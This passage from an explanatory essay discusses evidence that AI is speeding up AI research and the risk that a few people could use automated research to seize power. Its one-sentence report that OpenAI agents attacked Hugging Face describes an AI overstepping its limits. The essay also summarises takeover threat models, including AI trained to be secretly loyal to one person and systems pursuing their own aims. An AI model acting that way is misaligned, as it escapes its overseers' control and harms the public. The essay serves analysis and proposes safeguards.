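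This is a good explanation for the start of Anthropic's acceleration, and METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It explains less if AI's contribution has grown since then. METR believed it had, but most of the evidence isn't public.

### OpenAI's unexplained jump

In November, OpenAI published another kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text before any later training. Pachocki thought an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

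The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the yearly reduction in a model's uncertainty about the next token rose from about 2% to 14%.

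AI's help with research could have caused the jump, but gw offered another explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and once it solved its problems, it could apply everything its researchers had learned in the meantime and use all the chips it had accumulated. Brockman described the model OpenAI finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This explanation seems at least as likely as a sudden contribution from AI, because it accounts for the long period of slow progress before the jump.

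The loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's record too, but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index.

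OpenAI's jump in pretraining did not break the trend in broader capability indices. As an explanation, METR hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use extra output to work through a problem, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For now, OpenAI's loss record is better evidence of a change in its training than of the start of runaway AI research.

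### What forecasters made of the evidence

METR's assessment of Anthropic had the largest effect on the people behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, they had put the chance of this below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now they all expected one in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

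They were right to take seriously a result their model had not predicted, but their new dates depend heavily on one assessment of one company. Their earlier finding that events were moving at 65% to 75% of the story's pace used a different measure, so the new dates don't simply correct that finding.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought the assessment was strong evidence that AI would soon be able to automate AI research, because AI was already contributing more than he had expected. He thought it was weaker evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. A doubling in pace without faster growth in training compute counts against the view that extra researchers barely help, but a shortage of compute could still stop the acceleration at several times today's pace. Davidson remained unsure whether it would.

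The *AI 2027* group's forecasts changed so much in three months that they are a poor basis for confidence in any particular date. In the group's August update, Lifland gave a 10% chance that even an automated coder would not arrive until after October 2070, assuming that developers went as fast as they could. In November, Lifland and colleagues reported that the group's members put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

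### How a few people could matter again

Automated research could give a small group extraordinary power even if the group had built nothing itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a "superhuman coder", an AI that a company could run on 5% of its compute, with 30 copies for every human researcher. Each copy would work 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, so a company with 1,000 researchers would gain the equivalent of 900,000 top programmers. The few people who could direct these copies would control more engineering labour than any company has ever had.

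In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. In the past, anyone who attempted a coup needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and these people could refuse. A leader with enough capable AI could replace many of them. Davidson and his co-authors were concerned about three dangers in particular:

- Leaders of a government or company could openly build an AI workforce that was loyal to them.
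- Someone could train an AI to serve one person secretly, and later versions could inherit the loyalty because AI would be doing the training.
- A few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, develop weapons or break into computers.

Companies also depend on their employees' cooperation. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff helped to bring Altman back by threatening to leave. Employees could use the same threat against a chief executive who tried to do something terrible. Yudkowsky's plan of January 2000 had a similar safeguard, because engineers who disagreed with the institute's board could leave and start a rival. Neither safeguard would offer much protection if AI did the employees' work and the organization no longer needed them.

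Secrecy would also become easier. A company with thousands of researchers has trouble keeping a dangerous project quiet, but a few executives might run one with AI agents that wouldn't leak it to journalists. A lead over competitors could become more valuable, because with a research multiplier of 25, six months of work produces as much algorithmic progress as human researchers would make in more than 12 years. Rivals with similar AI would speed up as well, so the speedup helps the leader most if it has far more chips or keeps the better AI to itself.

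In one outcome of *AI 2027*, the company succeeds in controlling its superintelligence. Alexander wrote that power would then, by default, concentrate in "a double-digit number" of technology executives and members of the US executive branch. He thought this group would be too divided to form a very harsh dictatorship, but everyone else's protection from one would depend on its members continuing to disagree.

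All this requires AI to obey the people in charge. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't carrying out a plan of Altman's. If the strongest systems have aims of their own, a few leaders may only appear to control them, and Yudkowsky's original worry about the AI's goals applies again.

Today's version differs greatly from the original scenario, in which Yudkowsky imagined a few brilliant programmers who became powerful because they understood something nobody else did. The few people in today's version might be executives or officials who couldn't write the code themselves. They would rely on the work of thousands of employees and on hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips, which would be hard to hide.

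While an AI company still needs its employees, they can insist on rules about who may give orders to its AI and on records of what the AI was told to do. Governments can require outside inspections, and a board can refuse to let one executive control the strongest models alone. These measures would be much easier to introduce before AI takes over the research, because employees could still refuse to work.
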